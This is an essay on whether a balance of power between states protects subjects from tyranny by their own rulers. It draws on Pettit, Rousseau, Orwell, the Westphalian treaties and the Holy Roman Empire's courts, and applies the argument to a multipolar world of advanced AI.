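# Balance of power: security between states and tyranny within them

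## What a balance of power protects, and from whom

A balance of power is a distribution of strength among states in which none can overpower the rest. The phrase also refers to the policy of preserving this distribution by arming, forming alliances and at times going to war before one state grows strong enough to dictate to the others. European diplomats have argued in these terms since the later seventeenth century, and the idea remains central to the academic study of international relations. The policy's aim is external security, the safety of a state from conquest or coercion by other states.

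A ruler's subjects, meaning everyone under his power, citizens or not, may have more to fear from him than from any foreign army. Whether a balance between states helps them is a separate question. That question matters in the debate about advanced AI because one proposal is to spread the technology among several powers so that none can rule the world.

### Distribution and policy

Writers use "balance of power" loosely, which can mislead. Christopher McCallion writes in *Grand Strategy* (2024), a primer for Defense Priorities, a think tank that argues for American military restraint, that the phrase is commonly used to mean either any distribution of capabilities, however lopsided, or an equilibrium, a fairly even spread in which no state could dominate all the others. He points out that advocates of American primacy who want a "favorable" balance mean an imbalance. Only an equilibrium offers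 weaker states much protection.

A state can balance by mobilising its own wealth, technology and population for its armed forces, which McCallion calls internal balancing, or by allying with other threatened states, which he calls external balancing. Such alliances defeated the bids for European hegemony by Bourbon France, Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, an encyclopedia article on the history of the doctrine, add that its descriptive and prescriptive sides reinforce each other. If a balance will re-form whatever anyone does, it seems sensible to work for one, and because statesmen work for one, it re-forms more readily. They also think the phrase has always been more useful for polemic than for analysis.

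All this assumes that no government stands above the states. Realists, the school of thought most attached to the balance, call that condition anarchy, and infer that each state must rely on its own strength because it cannot count on the goodwill of others. Each state is nonetheless sovereign, which in international law, as *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) summarises it, means that it claims a monopoly of coercion inside its borders and the right to represent its people outside them. The companion rule of non-intervention forbids states to interfere by force or coercion in one another's domestic affairs.

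Sovereignty, security and legitimacy are different things, and a state may have one without the others. A small country can be sovereign in law and still lose its territory in a week. A great power can be protected by its army while its neighbours deny that its government is legitimate. The distribution of strength among states is multipolar when there are several great powers and bipolar when there are two, as in the Cold War. A singleton would be a single decision-maker with effective control of the whole world, so it cannot exist while a balance of power lasts.

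### Domination without interference

The danger at home needs to be defined as exactly as the danger abroad, and Pettit has done much to define it, most recently in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). He begins with interference. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it through deceit or manipulation, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person suffers domination in a choice when somebody else has the power to interfere in it at will, even if they never use it. Pettit's example is an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her speak at election time. She is still dominated, because she needs his permission to say what she likes.

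Writers in the republican tradition, which dates back to ancient Rome, have an older illustration of the same point, the slave with a kindly master. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the master may whip his slaves at will but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were just the absence of interference, these slaves would be largely free, and freer than a cruel master's slaves. A slave who learned to read his master's moods, and so stayed out of trouble, would grow freer year by year. Many people find that hard to accept. All the protection the slaves have depends on the master's mood, and on the republican view they gain freedom only when laws, institutions or norms reduce his power. The same applies to whole populations. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the American colonies lived in servitude although Britain governed them lightly, because the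 power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

Internal domination is a ruler's uncontrolled power over the people in his own territory, whether or not he uses it. Power can be uncontrolled even if it is predictable or just. Republicans disagree about what control requires. Some say power is controlled when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably bind it. Others, including Pettit, say the people subject to the power must themselves direct it. A ruler above the law has uncontrolled power on both accounts.

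Some critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. Pettit answers that an exceptionally kind master may give a slave that security and still be his master. The dispute matters little to the subjects of a cruel ruler, who suffer interference as well as exposure to it, but it matters more to the subjects of a mild ruler, whose successor may be harsher.

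### A free state and an unfree people

Roman republicans called domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pettit's 2016 article describes a benevolent despot whose subjects escape the first but not the second. His good laws protect them from one another and from businesses, so they can look each other in the eye without fear. But he can still interfere with any of them as he pleases, and they depend on his good will alone for his good service.

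A state can also be dominated. A stronger state dominates it by having the power to invade it, impose sanctions on it or shut it out of international bodies at will. Pettit adds that multinational corporations, transnational churches and bodies such as the World Bank can dominate states too. His test of a people's external freedom is whether its representatives can speak frankly with those of other countries, and not as supplicants. His test of freedom from one's own state is whether citizens who lose out under a law can put it down to tough luck rather than to a hostile or biased will at the top.

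A ruler may have a large army and a nuclear deterrent but answer to no courts or elections, like the rulers of the three states in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. His state is free from domination by other states, and his envoys speak frankly to all of them. But when he takes his subjects' land or their sons, they know he chose to do it, and the defences that keep foreign armies out give them no power over him.

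Pettit argues that a people needs external freedom to be free at all, because citizens cannot fully control a state that outsiders control. But he does not think external freedom is enough. He sees no harm in dominating a corporate body as such, and values a state's independence for the sake of the people who control the state. Gädeke (2016) explains that, on Pettit's model, only states fit to speak for their people have a claim of their own to non-domination, so oppressive states have none.

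A despot's subjects gain something from the security of his state, because a conqueror may oppress them or even wipe them out. This danger is part of McCallion's explanation of why states want to stay independent. Protection from a foreign ruler is worth a good deal to the subjects, but it does not free them from the despot.

### Balances between states and balances inside one

Inside a state, "balance" usually refers to separated powers, with a legislature that controls the money, courts that can overrule the executive, and elections that can remove it. Campbell and Burns treat this and the international balance as related devices, since both restrain people whom power might otherwise tempt, but the two work differently. States balance military power against military power, and the threat of war maintains that balance because no higher authority can. The American founders' constitution balanced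 different kinds of power, all derived from the people, who could limit, redistribute or withdraw them.

Subjects need that power of withdrawal, and the international balance does not give it to them. A foreign government is accountable to its own people or to nobody, and it rarely has any way to act on behalf of a rival's subjects except through pressure or war.

The two balances can even work against each other. Campbell and Burns observe that eighteenth-century rulers had to be able to wage war, and that the armed force they kept for this purpose also helped them control their own populations. Britain relied on a navy rather than a standing army, and people at the time knew that this mattered to the growth of British liberties. Yet Campbell and Burns also remark in the same passage that, in a sense, the international balance had to check rulers whom nothing at home could check. They are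 referring to aggrandizement, the use of a state's war potential for the ruler's own gain. A rival army is an obvious check on that, but much less obviously a check on what a ruler does in his own prisons.

Despite these differences, the international idea has domestic roots. Morten Skumsrud Andersen's *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power* (2016) traces the phrase through English pamphlets, letters and parliamentary debates. "Balance" had been a political metaphor since at least the fifteenth century, but Andersen finds that the balance of power became a commonplace of English argument only in the 1670s and 1680s. Its opposite was Universal Monarchy, in theory the rule of one tyrant over all kings and in practice hegemony over Europe. The case against Universal Monarchy borrowed from the republican case against tyranny at home, where a mixed constitution kept any one part from dominating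 the others. Franz Paul von Lisola, a diplomat for the Habsburg emperor, turned the argument against France in a 1667 pamphlet, and within a few years writers were using it to attack England for joining Louis XIV in war against the Dutch. Jonathan Swift described tyranny in 1701 as "the breaking of the balance by whatever hand", and he thought the rule of balance applied within states as well as between them.

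The historian Paul Schroeder disputes part of this story. He argues that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which put the Dutch prince William of Orange on the English throne, was about religion and domestic politics and had nothing to do with balancing France. Andersen replies that people at the time did not separate those concerns from the balance of power. His evidence is good on how they talked, which is what he set out to study, but it cannot show that a balance abroad made anyone freer at home.

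In a mixed constitution, the balance is between organs of one government, and it protects subjects because no organ can do as it likes with them. When the idea crossed from England to the Continent, the balance became one between states and was supposed to secure their autonomy. An Englishman in 1688 could treat these two aims as one because he thought French hegemony threatened both Parliament and the Dutch. But a subject whose own king was a tyrant could not rely on a balance between states to protect him.

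### The argument in premises

The case about AI applies this distinction to a multipolar AI world, one in which several states or other actors hold comparable advanced AI and none can overpower the others. Suppose that a malevolent ruler governs one of them: a person with strongly sadistic, psychopathic or narcissistic traits, who is willing to cause suffering or wants to. The argument then runs:

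1. A balance of power works by making attacks on other states costly.
2. A ruler's repression of his own subjects is not an attack on another state.
3. So a balance of power does not by itself deter repression.
4. Several AI powers checking one another would be a balance of this kind.
5. So they would not by themselves protect the subjects of a malevolent ruler among them.

The standard realist view is that a balance deters attack (1). Hegemonic stability theorists instead expect order to come from one dominant power, and according to McCallion, the prevalent opinion in the American foreign policy establishment is that weaker states tend to fall in with a prospective hegemon rather than resist it. Scholars also dispute whether a balance guarantees the independence of all states or only of the great powers. None of these objections is a reason to think a balance protects subjects from their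 own rulers. If balances deter conquest less well than realists suppose, they have less to offer anyone. States also balance against growing strength, not only against open attack. Repression that made a ruler stronger might therefore alarm his rivals, but they would be reacting to his strength, and a ruler who tormented his people without growing stronger would give them no cause for alarm.

Governments have not always acted on the claim that repression is not an attack on another state (2), though it looks true by definition. Andersen describes a later phase of the European debate, culminating at the Congress of Vienna in 1815, in which statesmen came to see good government in other countries as necessary to the balance and asked whether they might intervene in its name. When a regime's character counts as a threat to its neighbours, repression can lead foreign powers to intervene. Such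 intervention is an exception to the rule of non-intervention, and the intervening powers choose the cases according to their own fears.

Most of the serious disagreement concerns the words "by itself" in (3). A ruler with rivals may need willing soldiers and productive taxpayers, and may treat them better for that reason, even if no outsider intervenes. If this indirect restraint is strong, the inference still holds but is much less important.

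The step to AI (4) is an analogy that depends on a forecast. It assumes that rivals could stay close enough to one another for a balance to hold, and that whoever controls the systems, including companies, would behave roughly as states have. If one power pulled far enough ahead, there would be no balance, and a malevolent ruler could treat the whole world as he treats his own subjects. The conclusion (5) is therefore not an argument against dividing AI power, because rivals could keep such a ruler from extending his abuse beyond his own people, even if they did not protect those people.

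## Why deterring conquest does not deter tyranny

A government that is thinking of attacking a neighbour has to weigh what it could gain against its likely losses in the war and the chance of defeat. A balance of power increases both the likely losses and the chance of defeat, because other states ally with the neighbour or arm so that they could help it. If the government expects to lose more than it gains, it does not attack, whatever it thinks of the neighbour's right to exist.

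### How other states change an attacker's calculation

David Hume's essay *Of the Balance of Power* (1752) finds this reasoning in antiquity. Hiero, king of Syracuse, was an ally of Rome, but he sent help to Carthage when it was fighting its own mutinous mercenaries. Hume, following the Greek historian Polybius, explains that if Carthage had fallen, no one left could have resisted Rome, and Hiero would have kept his kingdom only as long as the Romans let him.

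Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1917), in *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe*, an English translation of essays from the 1750s, argues that each of a conqueror's options would fail. If he raises an army larger than all the others together, he ruins himself or fills it with bad soldiers. Better training gives him no lasting advantage, because every army is adopting the same discipline. Hunger and fortresses stop a sudden attack, while a slow advance gives his enemies time to unite. If he takes two partners, the rest of Europe is still stronger than the three of them, and they will quarrel over the spoils. Rousseau also thought that no ruler need fear losing his throne to a rival while the Holy Roman Empire lasted, because it lay in the middle of the continent, too big to conquer and constitutionally unfit to conquer anyone else. But he compared Europe's wars to waves that trouble the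 surface of the sea without changing its level, and said that they ravaged nations while bringing their sovereigns almost nothing.

Hans Morgenthau's *Politics Among Nations* (1948), which shaped the academic study of the balance of power after the Second World War, describes two patterns. In one, rivals confront each other directly, each arming or recruiting allies until neither can impose its will. In the other, they compete over a weaker country, which stays independent because neither will let the other have it. Morgenthau saw serious defects in both. No government can measure another's strength precisely, so each wants a margin of safety, which its rivals see as a threat. Great powers have also preserved the balance between themselves by carving up a weaker state, as Prussia, Austria and Russia did with Poland in the late eighteenth century.

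In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argues that balances of power tend to form wherever states want to survive and no government stands above them. He deliberately leaves out what kind of government each state has and compares states only by their capabilities. He simplifies to explain a few large patterns, so his theory cannot show that regimes make no difference, but it does show how little balancing depends on them. A threatened state gains more from an ally with forty good divisions than from one with ten, even if the stronger one is a tyranny and the weaker one is not.

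In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull lists goals that states share, among them the survival of the system of states, the independence of its members, and peace. The great powers have often put the system's survival above peace and the independence of particular members. Bull separates justice between states from what he calls human justice, the rights and duties of individual persons. Governments have made some room for claims of justice between states, but they find human justice dangerous because every state's sovereignty would be open to challenge if outsiders could enforce a person's rights against his own state. Bull therefore says governments keep a "conspiracy of silence" about how each treats its citizens.

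Bull's account of how governments rank order and justice differs somewhat from his own ranking. He held that order among human beings as a whole matters more than order among states, because states are only groupings of people. He also refused to say in general that order comes before justice, and thought one had to judge case by case. Realists who cite him for the view that stability must come first omit this part of his argument.

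### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and have no particular unit. A ruler represses his people, and a neighbouring government is considering conquering his country, which it values at 100. If the ruler has no allies, the neighbour has a 0.7 chance of winning, and the war costs it 30. If he has allies, its chance falls to 0.3 and the cost rises to 60. Repression brings the ruler 50 in money, obedience or pleasure, and costs him 20 in police, informers and lost output. A different outsider values freeing his people at 60, but it would have to fight the same war against the same forces.

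| Decision | Ruler without allies | Ruler with allies |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour conquers the country | 0.7 × 100 − 30 = +40 | 0.3 × 100 − 60 = −30 |
| Ruler represses his subjects | 50 − 20 = +30 | 50 − 20 = +30 |
| Outsider rescues the subjects | 0.7 × 60 − 30 = +12 | 0.3 × 60 − 60 = −42 |

The neighbour attacks when the ruler is alone but not when the ruler has allies. Allies lower the neighbour's chance of winning and raise the cost of attacking. The lower chance alone would bring the neighbour's expected gain down to 0, and the higher cost alone would leave it at +10. Together they make the attack a clear loss.

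With the same figures, attacking the ruler when he has no allies is worthwhile only for someone who values victory at more than about 43 (30 ÷ 0.7). Allies raise that threshold to 200 (60 ÷ 0.3). It rises as much for a liberator as for a conqueror, because the allies have promised to fight whoever invades.

### What would count as evidence

People who say that a balance of power "does nothing for subjects" may mean that it has no effect on repression, that it keeps outsiders from rescuing subjects, or that it strengthens the ruler at home. One of these claims can be true where another is false.

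The example assumes that a balance has no effect on repression, since it keeps +30 in both columns. This is reasonable as far as the allies' promise goes, because they have promised only to fight invaders. But the ruler's gains from repression might also depend on the foreign threats he faces. An external threat could make repression harder if he has to bargain with his subjects for soldiers and taxes, or easier if it gives him an excuse to jail his critics. To test for such effects, one could compare arrests, killings and taxes before and after a change in a ruler's external security that was unconnected with his own conduct, such as the collapse of a distant ally. Comparing secure tyrants with insecure ones would not be enough, because a ruler who is violent at home may also frighten his neighbours into uniting against him.

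A balance of power keeps rescuers out only if some state would otherwise intervene. In the example, the outsider values the rescue at 60, which lies between the thresholds of 43 and 200, so it would intervene only if the ruler had no allies. An outsider who valued the rescue at 20 would have stayed at home anyway, and the alliance would not have left the subjects worse off. Evidence that alliances prevent rescues must therefore concern intentions, such as letters, cabinet minutes or war plans showing that a government seriously considered intervening for the subjects' sake and gave up for fear of the ruler's allies. An absence of interventions proves little, because governments seldom care enough about foreigners' freedom to go to war for it. A rescue worth 60 to the rescuer may also be worth much less to the subjects if the war kills more of them than the ruler would have, or if the rescuer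 stays to rule them.

The balance strengthens the ruler when allies who need him send money, weapons or officers and he uses these at home. If such help cut his cost of repression from 20 to 10, his gain would rise from 30 to 40. Hume's example of Hiero's aid to Carthage fits here, although Hume did not use it this way. Polybius reports that Carthage had paid for its first war against Rome by taking half the harvest from Libyan farmers and doubling the taxes on Libyan towns, and that the Libyans then joined the mercenaries' revolt in large numbers. Hiero sent help to keep Rome in check, but it also helped Carthage put down these heavily taxed subjects. To show that this is common and not just possible, a historian would have to trace the aid to the forces that used it and estimate what the ruler could have done without it. The aid could have increased repression or reduced it, because allies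 sometimes make their help conditional on milder government.

### Saint-Pierre's promise to the kings

Eighteenth-century writers argued about the same problem when discussing a plan to replace the balance of power altogether. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French clergyman, published his project for perpetual peace in Europe during the congress at Utrecht in 1712 and 1713, which ended the War of the Spanish Succession. According to Dhondt's *Renonciations et possession tranquille*, the essential step was to fix the sovereigns' legal claims against each other, because these claims caused their quarrels. In Rousseau's summary, a permanent congress settles disputes, the members jointly make war on anyone who defies it, and each sovereign keeps the territory and form of government he had when he signed. The plan would have made rulers much more secure from one another than a balance does, so it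 is a good case for examining how such security affects everybody else.

Saint-Pierre had to persuade kings, so he offered them safety at home as well as abroad. He argued that peace would strengthen monarchs on their thrones and that a common army would make sedition and usurpation less likely (Spector 2009, *The Plan for Perpetual Peace*). In Rousseau's summary, the federation will uphold each sovereign's authority against rebellion as well as invasion, so he will be no less absolute and his crown will be safer. Saint-Pierre answered the objection that subjects would lose by this by arguing that tyranny would be no harsher under a system of peace than under a system of war.

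This reply addresses how harshly a tyrant rules but not how long he rules. Subjects who face their own king's army may one day defeat it, but they can hardly hope to defeat the armies of all Europe. Saint-Pierre did not want unlimited monarchy. Spector describes him as a reformer who hoped to curb abuses by spreading enlightenment and by electing an aristocracy of merit to run the administration. But his federation would also have protected kings who ignored this advice.

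Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (2023), in *Observações sobre o projeto de uma paz perpétua*, a Portuguese translation of comments he wrote in 1715, calls such a plan feasible in general and thinks that few things would be more useful. But in a passage that Spector quotes, he objected that Saint-Pierre, who had taken the Holy Roman Empire as his model, had left out an important part of it. Subjects in the Empire could bring cases against their princes and magistrates, whereas only rulers could appear before the new union's tribunal, so it would not hear a subject's grievance against his sovereign. Leibniz preferred to build European peace on a reformed Empire and Papacy, according to the summary of Leibniz (2012), *On the Works of the Abbé de St Pierre*.

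### Rousseau on rebellion and tyranny

Rousseau published his summary of the plan in 1761, but the criticism he had written to accompany it appeared only in 1782, after his death. In it, he asks why kings reject an offer so plainly in their interest. He answers that they care about only two things, extending their rule abroad and making it more absolute at home, and that each helps them achieve the other. A king uses men and money taken from one enslaved people to enslave another. War then gives him a pretext for new taxes and for a large standing army to keep his own people in awe. Sometimes he welcomes a war because it will weaken restless subjects. Rousseau concludes that aggressive princes "wage war at least as much on their subjects as on their ..."

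Rousseau also says, in C. E. Vaughan's translation, that it is "impossible to guarantee the prince against the rebellion of his subjects" without securing the subjects against the prince's tyranny at the same time, and that without this the federation could not last. He offers this as a reason why kings would refuse to join, since a king who signed would have to be just to his own subjects as well as to foreigners, and no king would put up with that. Classics of Strategy, in *"Abstract" and "Judgment" of Saint-Pierre's Project for Perpetual Peace in Europe*, finds the argument counterintuitive, because one would expect kings to like a promise to keep them on their thrones.

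The passage contradicts Rousseau's own summary, in which he tells kings that they will be as absolute as before. He probably wrote the summary to make the best case for Saint-Pierre and kept his own opinion for the criticism. In the criticism he gives no real argument for the claim and says only that anyone can see it. Perhaps he thought that a federation which had to crush every revolt that bad government provoked would soon wear out its armies or lose their loyalty. That is plausible for a union of nineteen powers with a standing duty to protect one another's thrones, but it does not apply to a balance of power. States in a balance do not generally promise to put down each other's revolts, so they have no such reason to care what causes them. An ally that wants to save a friendly tyrant may also find it easier to send troops once than to supervise his conduct for years.

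Rousseau had a different complaint about the balance. Spector quotes a fragment in which he says that most abuses in European states rest on the interests of the people who could end them, and that relations among the powers never leave any state the time or security to remake its constitution. So even a well-meaning king must put off reform, because his neighbours may attack during it. A federation would give him the time, but Rousseau expected it to fix each state's constitution as firmly as its frontiers. Subjects who wanted a different constitution would therefore have trouble getting one under either the balance or a federation.

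Rousseau found a connection between oppression and war but no safe way to break it. Spector rejects some commentators' view that he called for republics first and a federation of peoples afterwards, pointing out that he never proposes turning Europe's large monarchies into republics. Rousseau feared that imposing the federation by revolution might do more harm at once than it would prevent for centuries.

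### Orwell's unconquerable states

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a balance of power prevents conquest but does not protect people from their own rulers. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia are so evenly matched that no two of them together could conquer the third. They are always at war, in shifting alliances, but they fight over a disputed region at their edges and the cheap labour in it. According to a forbidden book within the novel, each ruling group is really fighting its own subjects. The rulers keep the war going because it uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and hard to govern, and because it keeps them frightened. Rousseau said something similar about kings, but he thought they still hoped to conquer other states.

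The forbidden book adds that older despots had to respect some facts, because a government that deceived itself about guns lost wars and could lose its independence. Rulers whom nobody can conquer no longer need to be efficient, even in war. If the fear of defeat ever made rulers govern better, a balance of power strong enough to remove that fear would also remove the benefit.

Orwell had worked out the military side of this in "You and the Atom Bomb," an essay that the London weekly *Tribune* published in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. He argues that cheap, simple weapons such as muskets and rifles have given ordinary people a chance against their rulers, while tanks, battleships and bombers have favoured despotism. The atomic bomb was so expensive that he expected only three or four states to make it. They would probably agree tacitly never to use it on each other,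 and everyone else would lose the power to revolt. Large wars might end, but the result would be what he called "a peace that is no peace." If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, it might have returned the world to barbarism, but it might also have ended the centralised police state.

The essay conflates two effects of expensive weapons. An atomic bomb deters foreign armies, but a ruler can hardly use it on a crowd in his own capital. To control the crowd, he needs police, informers and soldiers who will obey him. Orwell included these in the novel, but they do not follow from having the bomb.

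The world of the novel is stable only because Orwell assumes that its three powers have natural defences and roughly equal weapons, and that scientific progress has nearly stopped, so none of them gets ahead. Real balances have been less permanent than people living in them supposed. Rousseau thought that mountains, seas and rivers had more or less fixed the number and size of Europe's states, with the Germans as a bulwark in the middle. In his 1917 introduction to Rousseau's essays, Vaughan pointed out that the Germans had become the main threat to peace.

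Orwell also makes all three states economically self-sufficient and equally tyrannical, and has each forbid its people to meet foreigners. A balance of power does not require any of this. If one of the three were a tolerable place to live, people in the other two might hear about it, envy it and try to get there, and its government might publish what the other two governments were hiding.

Most of the stability comes from inside each state. The forbidden book lists four ways a ruling group can lose power: foreigners conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it allows a strong, discontented middle group to form, or it loses the confidence and will to rule. The balance of power prevents foreign conquest. To prevent the rest, the Party watches its members through telescreens, trains them not to notice contradictions, and keeps the masses poor and ignorant. A tyrant without these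 means could be safe from foreign armies and still be overthrown by his own subjects or officials.

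## What the Westphalian settlement did for subjects

Textbooks commonly date the system of sovereign states to the Peace of Westphalia, the two treaties that ended the Thirty Years War in October 1648. On this account, Europe's rulers agreed to respect one another's independence and leave one another's subjects alone. That would make the peace a clear case of states gaining security while their people lost any hope of outside help.

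Osiander (2001), in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*, argues that scholars of international relations measure the present against a past that is "largely imaginary". The German princes came out of the war with wide powers over their territories, but they still belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and were subject to its laws and courts. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, doubts that the model has fitted any period well, because rulers have always interfered in one another's domestic affairs, sometimes by force and sometimes under treaties both sides signed. Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, found that earlier writers associated the peace with various things, including the beginnings of collective security, and that "Westphalian system" acquired its present meaning of sovereignty, territory and non-intervention only from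 the late 1960s.

### The terms of 1648

The common account has some basis in the treaties, which German History in Documents and Images publishes in English extracts. Article VIII of the treaty signed at Osnabrück confirmed that the princes could freely exercise their territorial rights. It also let them ally with foreigners, as long as the alliances were not against the emperor, the Empire or the peace itself.

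Article V, however, limited the princes' power over religion. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, a prince could make his subjects choose between his religion and emigration. The negotiators of 1648 took 1624 as a benchmark instead. Lutherans under a Catholic prince who had worshipped publicly or privately at any time that year could continue to do so even if he objected. Subjects who had no such rights in 1624, and later took up a different faith from their lord's, were still to have liberty of conscience. They could pray at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own confession abroad. They could not be excluded from guilds, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion. If they emigrated, they could sell their property or leave it with relatives, and return to look after it without a passport.

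These rights had large gaps. The Habsburgs kept most of their hereditary lands outside the 1624 rule. Only Catholics, Lutherans and the Reformed (Calvinists) had protection, and Article VII forbade the toleration of other faiths. A lord could still order subjects without 1624 rights to leave. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg began expelling some 20,000 Protestants, and gave those without property eight days to leave, although the treaty entitled them to years. Most of them settled in Prussia, whose king welcomed them.

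All the parties to the peace, including France and Sweden, undertook to defend every article of it and to aid an injured party if peaceful means failed for three years. This gave the French and Swedish crowns a legal interest in how German princes treated their religious minorities. The Augsburg peace of 1555 had been stricter about interference. Patrick Milton's *The Early Eighteenth-Century German Confessional Crisis* (2016) quotes a clause of it that forbade any prince to shield another's subjects against their government. The rule against interference that people associate with 1648 is therefore closer to the one German princes had accepted in 1555, and the later peace made large exceptions to it.

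Milton argues that the guarantee made intervention more likely and helped to establish "internationally guaranteed minority rights". Close (2024), reviewing Milton's *Intervention and State Sovereignty in Central Europe, 1500–1780*, finds this argument persuasive. *Towards a Westphalia for the Middle East*, by Milton, Axworthy and Simms, takes the same view of the treaties and treats them as a model for that region. But the guarantors promised nothing about their own kingdoms. Louis XIV of France could defend German Protestants under the treaty, yet he did not break it when he outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685. Protecting subjects could also be a pretext for intervention. In Milton's account, the Thirty Years War was a series of interventions by powers that claimed to be rescuing subjects from tyrannical lords, and each intervention prolonged the fighting.

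### Suing a prince

German subjects could also take their rulers to court, a remedy that did not depend on foreign kings and that Leibniz found lacking in Saint-Pierre's plan. The Empire had two supreme courts, the Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court), over which the princes had much influence, and the Reichshofrat (Imperial Aulic Council), which sat at the emperor's court. According to *Prussia's Franconian undertaking* (Somsen, 2017), the two handled more than 220,000 cases of all kinds between 1495 and 1806.

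A village that objected to new labour services, or a town whose lord had taken its revenues, could hire a lawyer and petition one of these courts. The court could order the lord to stop and appoint neighbouring princes as commissioners to investigate the complaint. If the lord defied the court's judgment, it could order the commissioners to enforce it with troops, which contemporaries called an execution. Close notes that commissions were more common than armed force, and that most such interventions were in very small territories.

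The courts had little force of their own, but princes needed them. Somsen describes how the king in Prussia tried to secure the succession to Bayreuth, a principality in southern Germany, by buying out a poorer branch of his family. The deal needed the emperor's confirmation, one of the relatives appealed to the Reichshofrat, and the case lasted more than twenty years. Even a ruler with the second-largest army in the Empire had a reason to stay on good terms with the judges if he hoped to inherit land.

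Wolfgang Sellert's *Imperial Control of the Aulic Council* explains that, under the Reichshofrat's rules of 1654, the emperor could follow the court's assessment or decide otherwise as he pleased. Thousands of people still used it, and Sellert thinks that they trusted the emperor's reputation for justice and expected a quicker result than at the other court. A subject still depended on a ruler's goodwill, but he had a second authority to turn to when his prince mistreated him, and the emperor often had political reasons to listen.

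The larger princes were harder to sue. Many obtained privileges that stopped appeals from their own courts to the Empire's, although subjects could still complain to the imperial courts if the prince's courts refused to hear them. Help could also come late. Around 1630 the Reichshofrat's orders helped end the witch trials in the prince-bishopric of Bamberg, but by then the bishop's officials had executed hundreds of people.

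### The duke of Mecklenburg-Schwerin

Milton's book includes a long study of an intervention against Karl Leopold, who became duke of Mecklenburg-Schwerin, on the Baltic coast, in 1713. The duke wanted a standing army, and by law he needed the consent of the nobles and towns to tax them for it. When they resisted, he took the money by force and imprisoned town councillors of Rostock until they signed away the town's privileges. Many nobles fled. They and the town complained to the Reichshofrat, which ordered him to stop, but he ignored the order. In 1716 he married a niece of Peter the Great, whose troops were in Mecklenburg for a war against Sweden, and for a while nobody could safely move against him.

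In 1717 Emperor Charles VI told the elector of Hanover, who was also King George I of Great Britain, and the duke of Brunswick-Wolfenbüttel to enforce the court's orders. Their troops marched in early in 1719, when most of the Russians had gone. Karl Leopold's soldiers fought back, but he lost control of most of the duchy, and a commission in Rostock took over much of its administration. In 1728 the Reichshofrat suspended him and named his brother Christian Ludwig as administrator. The brothers were already fighting over their mother's inheritance before the same court, according to the catalogue of the Hanover archive on Archivportal-D. In 1733 Karl Leopold called on townsmen and peasants to help him recover the duchy, but he failed. He remained duke in name until he died in 1747.

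The nobles gained most. In 1755 a new duke accepted a settlement that confirmed their privileges, including wide powers over the peasants on their estates, and serfdom in Mecklenburg lasted until the 1820s. Peasants who had answered Karl Leopold's call may well have thought their landlords a worse danger than the duke. Still, the commission did not work only for nobles. Archivportal-D's *Rechtsstreit zwischen dem Schweineschneider Johann Heinrich Kniep in Güstrow* lists a 1727 file on a pig gelder who was suing a guild over his admission and his mother's burial. The file contains an order from the emperor to the king of Great Britain to enforce the man's claims.

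Hanover wanted the Russians out of northern Germany, and Charles VI wanted to show that he could still discipline a prince. Prussia disliked having Hanoverian troops so close and later secured a part in the enforcement. Hanover and Prussia both took Mecklenburg districts as security for their costs and kept them for decades. Milton accepts that the intervening parties had different aims, but finds that they shared a belief in "the unacceptability of arbitrary violence against subjects and fellow princes", which called for intervention. This shared belief explains why the nobles had a court to complain to, but one has to look to the Russian army to explain why troops took four years to arrive after the duke seized Rostock's privileges.

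In Nassau-Siegen, a much smaller principality that Milton also studies, Reformed subjects appealed for help against their Catholic prince in 1709. Between 1715 and 1721 they submitted religious grievances against the administration that had replaced him.

Other princes saw that they too could be removed. In 1741 delegates of the old princely houses asked that the next emperor promise not to remove a ruler from government, even provisionally, and to refer such cases to the Imperial Diet, where the princes themselves sat. The electors made this promise a condition of his election. The jurist Johann Jacob Moser connected it with the cases of Mecklenburg and Nassau-Siegen.

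### Utrecht and the Catalans

In 1713, the year of Karl Leopold's accession, the peace of Utrecht made the balance of power an explicit aim of treaty law. The War of the Spanish Succession had begun because a grandson of Louis XIV inherited Spain and might also have inherited France. He kept Spain as Philip V but gave up his claim to France, and French princes gave up theirs to Spain. The treaty between Britain and Spain justified these renunciations by the need for an "equal balance of power", as the best foundation for lasting friendship.

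The same treaty left the Catalans under Philip's rule. In 1705 Queen Anne's envoy had promised to protect their laws and liberties if they rose for Philip's Habsburg rival, and they did. At Utrecht the British obtained an amnesty for them and the same privileges as Philip's Castilian subjects, which in practice meant losing their own. Barcelona fought on alone until September 1714, and Philip then abolished Catalonia's institutions. The balance of power did not require this, but once Philip had renounced his claim to the French throne, Britain no longer needed to weaken him. The Catalans, unlike the nobles of Mecklenburg, could not appeal to a court above their king.

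### Wolff, Vattel and non-intervention

The stricter rule of non-intervention comes more from eighteenth-century philosophers than from the diplomats of 1648. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, argued in 1625 that a foreign ruler could wage war on behalf of people whom a tyrant was treating atrociously, even if they had no right to resist him themselves. Later writers were warier. According to Law & Liberty's *The Problem of Military Intervention*, Samuel Pufendorf suspected that such wars were paternalistic and was reluctant to allow them on behalf of strangers who had not asked for help. Miller, writing on the history of just war theory, says that thinkers of this later school came to equate justice between states with the rights of sovereigns. He calls them "Westphalian", though their views do not match the treaties well.

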